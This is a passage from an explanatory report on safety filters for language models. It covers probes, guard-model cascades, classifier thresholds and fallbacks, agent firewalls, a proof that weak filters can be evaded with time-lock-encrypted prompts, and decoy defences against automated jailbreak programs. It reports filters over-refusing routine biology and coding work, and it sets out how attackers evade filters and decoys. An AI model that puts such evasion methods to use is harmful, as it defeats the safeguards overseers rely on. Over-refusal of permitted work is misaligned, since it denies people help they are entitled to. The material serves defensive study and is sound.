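A list of forbidden words is the simplest filter, but a guard model can account for meaning. Llama Guard, from Meta, is a language model fine-tuned to label a prompt or reply "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, to give the category of harm. It learned its categories, such as violent crimes and self-harm, in training, so it suits a developer whose rules resemble Meta's. The cooking app might want to answer questions about the symptoms of poisoning but not about doses, and a general category is unlikely to distinguish between them.

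OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, another model with downloadable weights, takes as input the developer's written policy and the text to be judged. It reasons about how the policy applies, then gives a verdict. The cooking app's developer could change the rule about doses by editing the policy. But this reasoning takes more time and computation than assigning a category, which adds up if the filter has to check every message.

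A probe is much cheaper than any guard model because the main model has already done most of the work. At each token t, the probe multiplies the activations xₜ by learned weights w and adds a constant b:

zₜ = w · xₜ + b.

The formula p = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns this score, called a logit, into a probability of harm. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or about 20,000 times as many.

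Training such a probe is harder than the formula suggests, because the probe has to score an answer while the model is still writing it, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges start with the same harmless paragraph about fermentation, and only one goes on to explain how to grow a pathogen. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared paragraph towards 50%, since half the examples containing it are labelled "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues averaged the logits over 16 tokens and gave each position a weight proportional to e raised to that average. Positions that the probe scores as harmless then have almost no influence on training, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange is penalized heavily. The averaging also prevents one odd token from getting a whole answer flagged.

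The probe was tested on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, with the threshold set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, almost as low a rate as with a guard model made from Claude Haiku 4.5. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the guard models did, so chemists and biologists would notice its mistakes more than other users.

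Small details of a probe's design can greatly affect how well it works. In an earlier experiment, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*) found that a probe using the average activations of an entire prompt did worse than the smallest guard model they tried, because a short dangerous passage had little effect on the average of a long text. A probe that used the highest value of a moving average did about as well as a guard model 2% of the main model's size. They warned that nobody had yet attacked these probes directly.

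### The average cost of two stages

A developer can combine a cheap judge with an expensive one. In a cascade, the cheap one checks everything and escalates suspicious requests to the expensive one, which decides. Let c₁ and c₂ be the costs of the two stages and e the share of traffic that the first stage escalates. The average cost per request is

C = c₁ + e · c₂.

Cunningham and colleagues built two cascades. The first stage was a small guard model in one and a probe in the other. The small guard model used about a third as much compute as the second stage, whose compute the table sets at 1.

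| Design | First-stage cost | Share escalated | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong classifier on all traffic | none | all | 1 |
| Small guard model, then strong classifier | 0.33 | 10% | 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 |
| Probe, then strong classifier | almost 0 | 5.5% | 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055 |

In the first cascade, the small guard model uses 77% of the total compute (0.33 of 0.43), so escalating fewer requests would save little. Replacing the guard model with a probe cuts the system's compute to about an eighth.

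The cascade flags a request only if both stages classify it as suspicious, which keeps false refusals low even when the first stage escalates many harmless requests. In the probe version, the first stage escalated 5.5% of real traffic and the system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared all but about one in 110 of the escalated exchanges. The system also misses any attack that either stage clears. If the first stage escalated 98% of attacks and the second stage flagged 97% of those, the system would catch 95%. Attackers have a reason to concentrate on the first stage, which uses less compute, because the second stage can't stop an attack that was never escalated to it.

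### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic published the system with the probe in January 2026 as Constitutional Classifiers++. The name refers to the constitution Anthropic writes to produce the classifiers' training data, a list of rules in ordinary language that is separate from the constitution describing Claude's character. According to Anthropic, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with synthesizing Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents. Language models generate harmful and harmless examples that illustrate the rules, in many languages and formats. The classifiers learn from these examples and do not read the constitution while they run, whereas gpt-oss-safeguard does read its policy. This saves computation, but changing the rules requires new examples and more training.

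The version built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses a probe on all traffic and a second-stage classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. For escalated exchanges, it combines their logits:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier).

Suppose the probe gives an exchange a logit of 2, or an 88% probability of harm, and the classifier gives it −3, or 5%. The combined logit is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, or 44%, and the filter refuses if that is above the threshold. The combination works better than either part alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. In tests on red-teaming data, their scores agreed less than the scores of two guard models did.

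Anthropic ran the system on real Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025 without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of requests. The company had reported 0.38% for the original system a year earlier. Part of that drop came before the new design, since the version of the older system that Cunningham and colleagues used for comparison refused 0.073%.

| System | Computing cost (previous system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
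|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two guard models in a cascade | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier in a cascade | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The final system refused slightly more traffic than the two before it, so its advantages are lower computation and resistance to attack. It needs about a fortieth of the computation of the exchange classifier. Most of that saving comes from the cascade, and the rest comes from a newer second-stage model that needs about a third of the old exchange classifier's computation. Anthropic estimates that the whole system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

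Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system and made 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak, meaning one that got the model to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. One vulnerability is too few to estimate a precise rate, but the three systems that read whole exchanges had a combined 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate, so the improvement is probably real. The lack of a universal jailbreak is weaker evidence of improvement, because the bounty hunters who attacked the cascade of two guard models also found none, while experts outside that programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

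The earlier calculation of how many flagged people are innocent used this 0.05% flag rate as the rate of false flags. The true rate of false flags must be somewhat lower, because the 0.05% includes correct flags. The flag rate also limits how common attacks can be. The first generation of these classifiers blocked about 95% of jailbreaks in tests, cutting their success rate from 86% to 4.4%. If the new system catches the same share, at most about 530 requests in a million can be malicious attempts on the subjects it covers. Ordinary traffic therefore can't contain 10,000 malicious requests in a million, as in the earlier case, at least for these weapons.

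### Where to set the threshold

Anthropic intentionally sets its thresholds to catch some requests that are probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin and explains that Claude Fable 5 got a much larger one than any earlier model. A request has to look very clearly safe to pass, so an attacker who gets just past the threshold usually reaches only borderline material and needs a better method to get the most dangerous help.

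For cybersecurity, Anthropic published the four classes of request that it trains Fable 5's classifiers to distinguish.

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
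| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, though some false refusals occur |

The second class includes everyday work by security professionals. Anthropic writes that whether a case is legitimate or harmful depends on context, particularly who is doing the work and with what authorisation.

Pressure to block one technique can make a filter flag too many harmless requests. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic's tests showed that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the change did little to limit what attackers could do.

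Anthropic has also reduced false refusals by retraining a classifier. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes rewriting the constitution over several weeks to specify in detail which benign uses were exempt, consulting experts, generating new training data and retraining the classifier. Biology fallbacks dropped by about 85%. Anthropic verified that the new classifier still generally catches dangerous and dual-use research, but it published no catch rate. It's therefore hard to tell how much of the drop came from more accurate classification rather than a more permissive policy.

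Questions about understanding symptoms should now pass, while toxicology still triggers a fallback. A question about when death cap symptoms begin belongs to both.

### What a flag triggers

How broad a filter can reasonably be depends on what happens when it flags something. A filter that ends the conversation has to be precise, but more mistakes are acceptable if it only hands the question to a slightly weaker model.

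Claude Fable 5's visible fallback to Opus 4.8 relied on this. At launch in June 2026, Anthropic reported fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, because a session may contain many requests and Fable's classifiers covered most of biology and chemistry, not just weapons. Still, a filter that refused outright in one of every twenty or thirty sessions would probably annoy far more people.

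Opus 5, released later that summer, falls back to another model less often. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a probe that checks every request and a second model that judges the input and output of any request the probe flags. This is the same basic design as Constitutional Classifiers++. Opus 5 hands over flagged cybersecurity requests but answers biology questions itself, because Anthropic considers it less dangerous than Fable 5 in biology.

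Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two current models as the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable and a verification programme for organisations that want Mythos. The table shows where flagged requests go, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

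| Flagged request | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology | No fallback | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Some work on developing frontier language models | No fallback | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Fable 5 at first limited the language-model category silently, which led to what Willison calls a huge outcry. The replacement model differs by subject. Opus 5 takes the biology requests because it is weak enough in that subject, but it has its own restrictions in cybersecurity, so cybersecurity requests go to the older Opus 4.8.

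When Fable 5.2's classifiers flag a request, the app reruns it on the replacement model, and the conversation stays on that model until the user switches back. Users can turn automatic switching off, and a flag then pauses the conversation. Developers who call the model from their own programs have to set up fallback themselves, and until they do, a flagged request stops. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can trigger a flag without typing anything suspicious. Anthropic tells users to expect high fallback rates even for routine cybersecurity work, and doesn't recommend Fable for professional biology research.

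Fallback can also affect accuracy. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 hallucinates more than Fable 5 and recalls facts less well. A biologist whose question goes to Opus 5 may therefore receive more false statements, even though the filter hasn't changed any model. The notice lets the biologist know that the answer came from the less reliable model.

### Whether filters judge more than the wording

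LatchBio's benchmark pairs routine biology tasks with tasks that conceal a hazard, and its results give some reason to doubt that current filters judge the danger itself. In most of the 16 combinations of model and agent software tested, the provider's filter refused more tasks than the model did. With GPT-5.5, for example, the provider's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model refused 4%.

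Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on concealed hazards. Across the 16 combinations, the correlation between the two rates was 0.91, where 1 would mean that they rose together in a straight line. LatchBio bases its conclusion about surface language on this correlation. Routine tasks often contained words such as "pathogen", and the hazardous ones were deliberately written without obvious terms but still contained technical phrases such as "DNA assembly".

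The correlation alone doesn't establish this. Suppose three filters refuse 10%, 30% and 50% of routine tasks, and 50%, 70% and 90% of hazardous ones. The correlation is exactly 1, although each filter is much more likely to refuse a hazardous task. The rates rise together because some filters are stricter than others. A better reason to suspect the wording is that nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. A filter that detected danger should have refused the hazardous tasks more often.

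LatchBio also asked the agents to judge whether each task should be accepted, instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok then correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, up from 13%. LatchBio takes this as a sign that reasoning may help, but GPT-5.5's own refusals of routine tasks reached 20% under the same instruction. Asking the model to look for danger may have made it more suspicious in general. The filters blocked so many tasks that the models made too few decisions to settle the question.

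### Firewalls for agents

An agent that books a holiday has to exchange messages with other companies' agents, and an attack on it may look like ordinary business. A hotel's agent might ask for more personal data than a booking requires, or claim that the last room will be gone in five minutes. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) proposes restricting what can pass in either direction, so the firewall doesn't have to identify which messages are malicious.

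One firewall handles incoming messages. A language model converts each message into a form with fixed fields, such as the price per night or the dates. An ordinary program then checks every field and deletes anything the form doesn't allow. "About 145 euros a night, and you'd better hurry" becomes a price of 145, since the form has no field for urgency. Names can't be checked against a list, so the program replaces them with labels such as "hotel_3". This keeps an instruction hidden in a hotel's name from reaching the assistant. If the language model makes an error or is tricked, the program still removes whatever doesn't fit the form.

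The other firewall filters the user's data before the assistant sees it. It replaces a home address with "Paris area" and an exact age with "adult", and removes bank details. It never reads messages from outside, so an outside agent can't manipulate it into revealing more. A language model derives the rules for both firewalls from sample conversations in each field, such as travel or insurance.

Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the firewalls with 864 attacks in travel planning, real estate and insurance. The table gives the travel results. The last column shows how much of the required planning the assistant completed in the privacy tests.

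| Model | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Manipulation that succeeded | Planning completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.8% → 7.3% | 4.4% → 1.1% | 95.2% → 98.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% → 9.2% | 32.6% → 2.3% | 90.5% → 86.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% → 8.1% | 19.0% → 1.2% | 83.1% → 96.2% |
| GPT-5 | 88.5% → 7.8% | 55.3% → 3.3% | 96.6% → 95.6% |

The firewalls had little effect on how many tasks the models completed. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro's completion rate fell by more than a percentage point, and two models completed more tasks than before, probably because the firewalls removed distractions. These figures may make the effect on task completion look slightly better than it would be in ordinary use, because they come from conversations in which the outside agent was attacking. An honest agent would introduce fewer distractions, and the firewalls would still remove useful details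 that don't fit the form.

Generalising the data worked much better than withholding items. Abdelnabi and colleagues compared the two firewalls with an adapted version of an earlier defence, which either passes each item in full or blocks it. With GPT-5, 67.3% of privacy attacks succeeded against that defence, compared with 5.5% against the two firewalls. Planning a trip requires some information about where the traveller lives, so a filter that can only pass or block items has to reveal the whole address.

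The form doesn't block lies that fit its fields. An outside agent can still invent a low price or offer an unnecessary insurance add-on in valid terms, and most of the manipulation that still succeeded involved unnecessary offers of this sort. The method also needs a subject with a limited vocabulary. Programming or open-ended research would require many free-text fields, and stripping the text from them would remove much of the useful content. Each firewall also adds a language-model call to every turn.

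### What a weaker filter can't catch

A filter normally has to be much cheaper than the model it guards. If it were equally powerful, the developer could use the filter's model as the product, and would also have to make sure that the filter itself was safe. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this difference in computing power can leave room for attacks. Their main theorem concerns input filters and assumes the following:

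- The filter runs significantly faster than the model.
- The filter's developer can try prompts on the model, but the filter has no full access to the model's architecture and weights when in use.
- The filter must pass harmless prompts with high probability, and there are a great many different harmless prompts.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that take a set amount of computing time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

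Under these assumptions, there are models for which an attacker can write harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from harmless ones.

The puzzle in the proof asks for the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n, where n is the product of two secret primes p and q. Anyone who doesn't know the primes has to square r, take the remainder, and repeat this t times. The person who chose the primes can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent:

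e = 2^t mod (p − 1)(q − 1), and then the solution is r^e mod n.

If p = 7 and q = 11, then n = 77. With r = 2 and t = 10, repeated squaring modulo 77 gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The shortcut is to divide 2^10 = 1,024 by 6 × 10 = 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, and then calculate 2^4 = 16. With huge primes and t in the billions, the shortcut is still quick, but the squaring takes a long time.

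In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the attacker can generate a prompt with one, using these digits in place of the random numbers. The result reads like any harmless prompt. The target model recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that runs faster than the model runs out of time before it can detect the hidden request.

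No ordinary model does this. Ball and colleagues built a model that does for their proof, and they acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. The theorem rules out a general method for building a reliable weak filter around any model. It doesn't show how often a filter around Claude or GPT will fail, and red-teaming is better evidence of that.

An output filter could still stop the attack if the model's answer were openly harmful. But a second theorem shows that an output can be harmful in a way that no efficient filter can detect, even one with more computing power than the model. In that proof, the harm depends on a puzzle too hard for both the model and the filter, and it appears only when somebody acts on the output. This matters more for answers whose consequences are hard to judge, such as a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain customers, than for a nerve agent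 recipe, which an expert can recognise on reading it.

A probe falls outside these theorems because it reads the model's internal activations. The model in the main proof has to decrypt the harmful request before carrying it out, so the decrypted request must appear somewhere in its computation. A probe could look for it there without solving the puzzle again, but a probe trained on ordinary requests might not recognise it.

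## Misleading attackers from outside the model

A filter that detects a suspect request can return a decoy instead of a refusal. The decoy is harmless text that resembles the forbidden answer. Researchers have built several systems that do this without changing the main model's weights, mostly to mislead the programs attackers use to search for jailbreaks. Decoys often fool these programs, but they may improve a good filter less than the headline results suggest.

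### Why a refusal helps an automated attack

An automated attack runs in a loop. One model writes a prompt, the target system answers, and a second model, the judge, scores how close the answer comes to what the attacker wants. The first model uses the scores to write its next prompts. A person may check a few of the highest-scoring answers, since reading thousands would take too long.

Most models refuse in similar words, so even a simple judge can recognise a refusal and mark the attempt as a failure. If the judge accepts a decoy, the attack program wrongly records a success. It then stops, or bases its next prompts on one that didn't work.

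*Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that attacks improve between attempts. Of 100 sampled attacks on a system with an input filter, 12 had succeeded after one attempt, 36 after three, 80 after four and all 100 after five. The sample seems to contain only attacks that eventually succeeded, so the last figure doesn't show that the filter always fails. The better evidence is the jump at the fourth attempt, which brought 44 new successes, compared with 10 at the third. If the prompts had not been improving, each attempt should have brought no more new successes than the one before. The test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the refusals.

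### How the systems write decoys

Zhao and colleagues' system, ProAct, acts only when the main model refuses or another filter flags the request. One language model detects the refusal and summarises the topic in a few words. A second writes a decoy from that summary, typically a meaningless string of emoji or code presented as containing detailed instructions. A third model stands in for the attacker's judge. If it rates the decoy unconvincing, it sends its reasons back to the second model, which writes another decoy.

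*HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) deals with conversations that start with harmless questions and move gradually towards a forbidden one. It is named after the honeypot, a decoy computer that security teams set up to attract and study intruders. HoneyTrap uses four agents, which are language models with different instructions. The first delays its replies and keeps them vague. The second writes replies full of technical terms that seem to bring the attacker closer to success but contain nothing usable. The third records the conversation and identifies the attacker's methods. The fourth coordinates the others and makes the replies more deceptive as suspicion of the user grows.

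*Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (Soosahabi and Namsani, 2026) describes an approach called detect-and-misdirect. A guard model checks the main model's answers, and a separate program replaces any it flags with a decoy. The decoy has a friendly opening that seems to accept the task, about 200 words of harmless text, and a follow-up question. The program produces the harmless text by shuffling the words of the request, adding a few more, and having a language model expand the result into readable text. This text stays near the topic but doesn't carry out the request. The follow-up question adds no useful content, but in a separate test it noticeably raised the judge's scores.

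Soosahabi and Namsani favour a separate component partly because teaching a large general model when to mislead might make it hallucinate more. They do not test this risk.

### What decoys add to blocking

Zhao and colleagues tested ProAct on six models, with four attack programs and four sets of harmful requests. The average drop in attack success rate ranged from 11 percentage points for GPT-5-mini, which already resisted most attacks, to 61 points for Qwen2.5-7B. They also combined ProAct with ordinary filters around GPT-4.1-mini. The table shows those results, averaged over the two strongest attack programs and all four sets of requests.

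| Defence around GPT-4.1-mini | Attack success without ProAct | Attack success with ProAct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | 32.5% |
| Input filter | 60.6% | 25.0% |
| Output filter | 30.4% | 18.8% |

An output filter that blocked answers did slightly better than ProAct alone, and the two together did better than either. The gain depended heavily on the attack. With both defences, X-Teaming, a program that attacks over several turns, succeeded at most 2% of the time, while DAGR, which uses single prompts, succeeded 30% to 41% of the time.

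An independent test found a smaller effect. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a competing defence, placed ProAct around GPT-4o and ran five multi-turn attacks. ProAct reduced the average success rate from 58.3% to 42.4%, while Qwen3Guard, an ordinary guard model, reduced it to 40.4% by blocking. ProAct cut the success rate of two attacks by 30 percentage points or more, but that of ActorBreaker by only three.

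Li and colleagues tested HoneyTrap on 100 hostile conversations of three to ten turns, covering seven kinds of attack. They compared it with four defences that add text to the prompt. The table shows the total number of successful attacks across all seven kinds.

| Main model | Successful attacks with HoneyTrap | Successful attacks with the best other defence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6 of 100 | 9 of 100 |
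| GPT-4 | 6 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 of 100 | 23 of 100 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 of 100 | 25 of 100 |

The averages that Li and colleagues publish show a larger advantage for HoneyTrap than these totals do on three of the models (5.7% against 11.8% on GPT-4, for example), but a smaller one on Llama (14.0% against 22.2%). In the totals, the advantage is clear on Llama and Gemini, but the differences on the two GPT models could easily be chance. Human reviewers who rescored conversations found harmful answers in 6% of those with HoneyTrap and 5% of those with Self-Reminder, which only adds an instruction to behave responsibly.

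HoneyTrap did produce far more evasive answers. Its "mislead success rate" was between 53% and 67%, at least 1.8 times that of any other defence on the same model. However, a conversation counts towards this rate if a judge model scores at least one reply exactly 2 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, whether or not an attacker would believe the reply.

### How many of the attacker's finds are real

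Soosahabi and Namsani's probability model shows what decoys can achieve when an attacker has time to check only a few results. Let q be the probability that the unprotected main model would give a harmful answer to an attack prompt. The defender uses a detector to recognise harmful answers, and the attacker uses a judge to do the same. Either can miss a harmful answer or flag a harmless one.

| | Misses a harmful answer | Mistakes a harmless answer for a harmful one |
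|---|---|---|
| Defender's detector | β₁ | α₁ |
| Attacker's judge | β₂ | α₂ |

The judge's positive predictive value, η, is the share of the answers it accepts that are really harmful. Suppose first that the defender blocks every flagged answer and that the judge always recognises a refusal. For the judge to accept a harmful answer, the model has to produce it, the detector has to miss it and the judge has to recognise it. If the detector and the judge make unrelated errors, the probability of this is

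qβ₁(1 − β₂).

The judge can also accept a harmless answer by mistake. This requires the model to produce a harmless answer, the detector to let it through and the judge to get it wrong, with probability

(1 − q)(1 − α₁)α₂.

Dividing the first probability by the sum of the two gives

η = qβ₁(1 − β₂) / [qβ₁(1 − β₂) + (1 − q)(1 − α₁)α₂].

For example, suppose q = 0.1, the detector misses 10% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and the judge misses 10% of harmful answers and wrongly accepts 5% of harmless ones. In 10,000 attempts, the model produces 1,000 harmful answers. The detector misses 100 of them, and the judge accepts 90 of those. Of the 9,000 harmless answers, 8,910 get past the detector, and the judge wrongly accepts about 446. So 90 of the about 536 accepted answers, or 17%, are harmful.

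Now suppose the defender replaces each flagged answer with a decoy, and the judge accepts a share γ = 0.8 of the decoys. The detector flags 900 harmful and 90 harmless answers, which makes 990 decoys, and the judge accepts 792 of them (0.8 × 990). If the attacker checks K accepted answers, the chance that at least one is real is 1 − (1 − η)^K. The last row of the table uses K = 10.

| Answers the judge accepts in 10,000 attempts | Blocking | Decoys |
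|---|---|---|
| Really harmful | 90 | 90 |
| Ordinary harmless answers | 446 | 446 |
| Decoys | 0 | 792 |
| Share really harmful (η) | 16.8% | 6.8% |
| Attacker's success after ten checks | 84% | 50% |

The formula that Soosahabi and Namsani give for misdirection leads to the same figure:

η = 1 / [1 + (1 − q)(1 − α₁)α₂ / (qβ₁(1 − β₂)) + γ(q(1 − β₁) + (1 − q)α₁) / (qβ₁(1 − β₂))].

With these values, it gives 1 / (1 + 4.95 + 8.8) = 1 / 14.75, or 6.8%.

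Decoys only make the harmful answers that the detector missed harder to find, so the first row of the table is the same in both columns. An attacker willing to check 26 answers instead of ten would again have an 84% chance of success. If the detector missed 3.6% of harmful answers instead of 10%, with the same false alarms, plain blocking would reduce the attacker's chance to about 50%, as decoys do, without giving anyone a false answer.

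Soosahabi and Namsani's main theoretical result is more favourable to decoys. As the number of attempts grows, the attacker's chance of success can approach certainty under blocking, while decoys keep it below a fixed limit. This contrast depends on the worst case, q = 1, in which every prompt would work on an unprotected model. In that case, every answer that isn't a refusal under blocking is harmful, so the attacker needs only one to get through. With decoys and the same error rates as before, only 11% of the accepted answers are real, and checking ten of them finds at least one real answer 69% of the time.

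When q = 0.1, the judge's ordinary mistakes also limit the attacker under blocking. With ten checks, the attacker succeeds about 84% of the time, however many prompts the program tries. The limit with decoys applies only to a fixed number of checks in one round of the attack. More checks or more rounds bring the attacker closer to certain success.

The model treats q as constant within a round, so it leaves out one possible advantage of decoys. In a real attack, accepted decoys could also lead the program to write worse prompts in later rounds. Soosahabi and Namsani expect this to strengthen the defence.

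### Results against real attack programs

Soosahabi and Namsani wrote decoys for 500 harmful requests and gave them to six judges, which accepted between 43% and 98% of them, so the 80% in the example is realistic. They then used the measured error rates to simulate attacks with 100 attempts and one check. Blocking often left the attacker almost certain to succeed in the worst case, while decoys kept the chance of success at or below 16.5% for every combination of detector and judge.

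They also ran three complete attack programs, with 50 harmful goals for each and Llama Guard 3 as the detector. The main models were Vicuna, an older open chat model, and a version of Llama 3 with its refusals removed. Two other language models checked the final non-decoy answers that the programs claimed as successes, and a person settled any disagreements.

| Attack program and main model | Real successes with blocking | Real successes with decoys | Runs that ended with an accepted decoy |
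|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzz, Vicuna | 10 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 44 |
| GPTFuzz, Llama 3 | 10 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 42 |
| PAIR, Vicuna | 5 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 43 |
| PAIR, Llama 3 | 5 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 47 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, Vicuna | 3 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 5 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, Llama 3 | 8 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 26 |

In total, real successes fell from 41 to 1 in 300 runs. This is better evidence than ProAct's own figures, which come from the attack programs' reports. Much of the drop depends on the programs stopping as soon as their judge accepts an answer. GPTFuzz stopped after about seven attempts on average with decoys, compared with 34 to 38 with blocking. An attacker who recognised the decoy could let the program continue.

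With Vicuna, AutoDAN-Turbo failed differently, using up its attempts without reporting a success in 45 of 50 runs. The decoys may have misled its search as well, but the evidence is weak because the attack had found only three real answers under blocking.

### When decoys stop working

A defender can send a decoy only after detecting something. If the detector in the example missed half of the harmful answers, an attacker with ten checks would succeed 99.9% of the time against blocking and 98% of the time against decoys. An attacker can also prepare a prompt on another model and use it once. There is then no search to mislead, and the defense depends on whether the detector catches the prompt.

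The attacker can also use a stricter judge. Soosahabi and Namsani combined their six judges and varied how many had to accept an answer and how high its score had to be. The most lenient combination accepted 71% of decoys and missed 3% of harmful answers, while the strictest accepted 8% and missed 18%. The stricter judge seems better for the attacker overall, although Soosahabi and Namsani present the choice as a trade-off. With a detector that misses 5% of harmful answers and five checks per round, the stricter judge raised the upper limit on the attacker's success from 29% to 88%.

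A simpler adaptation helped the attacker less. They told PAIR's judge that the target might return cooperative but useless answers, and repeated each apparently successful prompt to see whether it worked again. PAIR's successes against decoys then rose from none to 2 of 50 goals, compared with 5 under blocking. Of its 37 claimed successes, 35 were still decoys. The judge was a language model released in 2025, and newer models may recognise decoys more easily.

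How easily an attacker can check a result matters even more. Soosahabi and Namsani exclude attacks whose results can be confirmed directly and easily, such as obtaining a secret key. For the same reason, decoys work better for slow laboratory procedures than for malicious code. An attacker may still recognise some decoys without trying them out. Many of ProAct's decoys are strings that supposedly contain encoded instructions, and decoding them would expose them as fake in seconds.

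Honeypots, or decoy computers, provide some evidence about attackers who expect deception. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test in which an AI agent built for break-in testing identified honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt listed signs to look for, and in 19% without the list. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) points out that an agent, unlike a fixed script, can use such signs to decide that a computer isn't worth attacking. A decoy text has fewer features to examine than a decoy computer, so these figures may not apply to it. Soosahabi and Namsani note from earlier work on cyber deception that expecting decoys could also discourage some attackers, but nobody seems to have tested this with language models.

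### Misleading the judge without changing the facts

Gong and colleagues' own defence, D-Judge, makes a harmless answer look more harmful to the attacker's judge while keeping its meaning. A small language model rewords every answer, and a second model checks that the original and the new version imply each other. In one example, D-Judge turned a statement that some people share copyrighted files illegally into a direct instruction to do so, with the same methods and the same warning about fines and prison. The judge then scores the answer too high, and the attack program bases its next prompts on that score.

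D-Judge cut the average success rate of the five attacks mentioned earlier from 58.3% to 8.6%, a much larger reduction than ProAct achieved. Telling the judge that answers might have been reworded made little difference. When X-Teaming continued after its judge gave the highest score, its success rate rose from 17% to 31%, still well below the 73% without a defence. The choice of judge mattered more. In a separate test, D-Judge cut X-Teaming's success rate from 52% to 6% with GPT-4o as the judge, but only from 65% to 35% with the newer GPT-5.4. Gong and colleagues don't expect D-Judge to work against prompts that an attacker prepared on another model.

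D-Judge should do less damage to accuracy than a decoy, because the user still receives the original information. However, it rewords every user's answers, which reduced GPT-4's average score on MT-Bench, a set of varied tasks, from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10. The writing score fell from 9.65 to 8.25, and the mathematics score didn't change. These scores may exaggerate the loss, because a language model gave them and D-Judge is trained to change such scores. Results on a test of following exact instructions barely changed. Human reviewers found that about one in ten rewordings that passed the check changed the amount of usable information. An honest person who asked about copyright law could still get an answer that seemed to recommend breaking it.

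### Harmful text inside a decoy

A model told to write a decoy can give a harmful answer instead. Soosahabi and Namsani tried simply instructing a model without refusals to write relevant but misleading answers. Some of the answers the judge scored highly were genuinely harmful, because the model had ignored the instruction to mislead.

Soosahabi and Namsani's main method uses the same model, since ordinary models often refuse to write about harmful requests at all. Shuffling the request's words before the model writes the long middle part makes it less likely to carry out the request, but the model still reads the original when it writes the opening and the question. In the tests with complete attack programs, 207 runs ended with an accepted decoy, and Soosahabi and Namsani confirmed that none contained harmful output. This is encouraging, but still compatible with a leak in about one decoy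 in 70. ProAct reduces the risk by giving the decoy writer only a short summary of the topic.

A second filter could check each decoy before it is sent, but it might block harmless ones too. Llama Guard classified 98% of Soosahabi and Namsani's harmless decoys as unsafe, so an operator who used it for this check would have to exempt the decoys or lose nearly all of them. A human reviewer could tell a convincing decoy from a leak, but would be too slow for a live conversation.

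### What honest users receive

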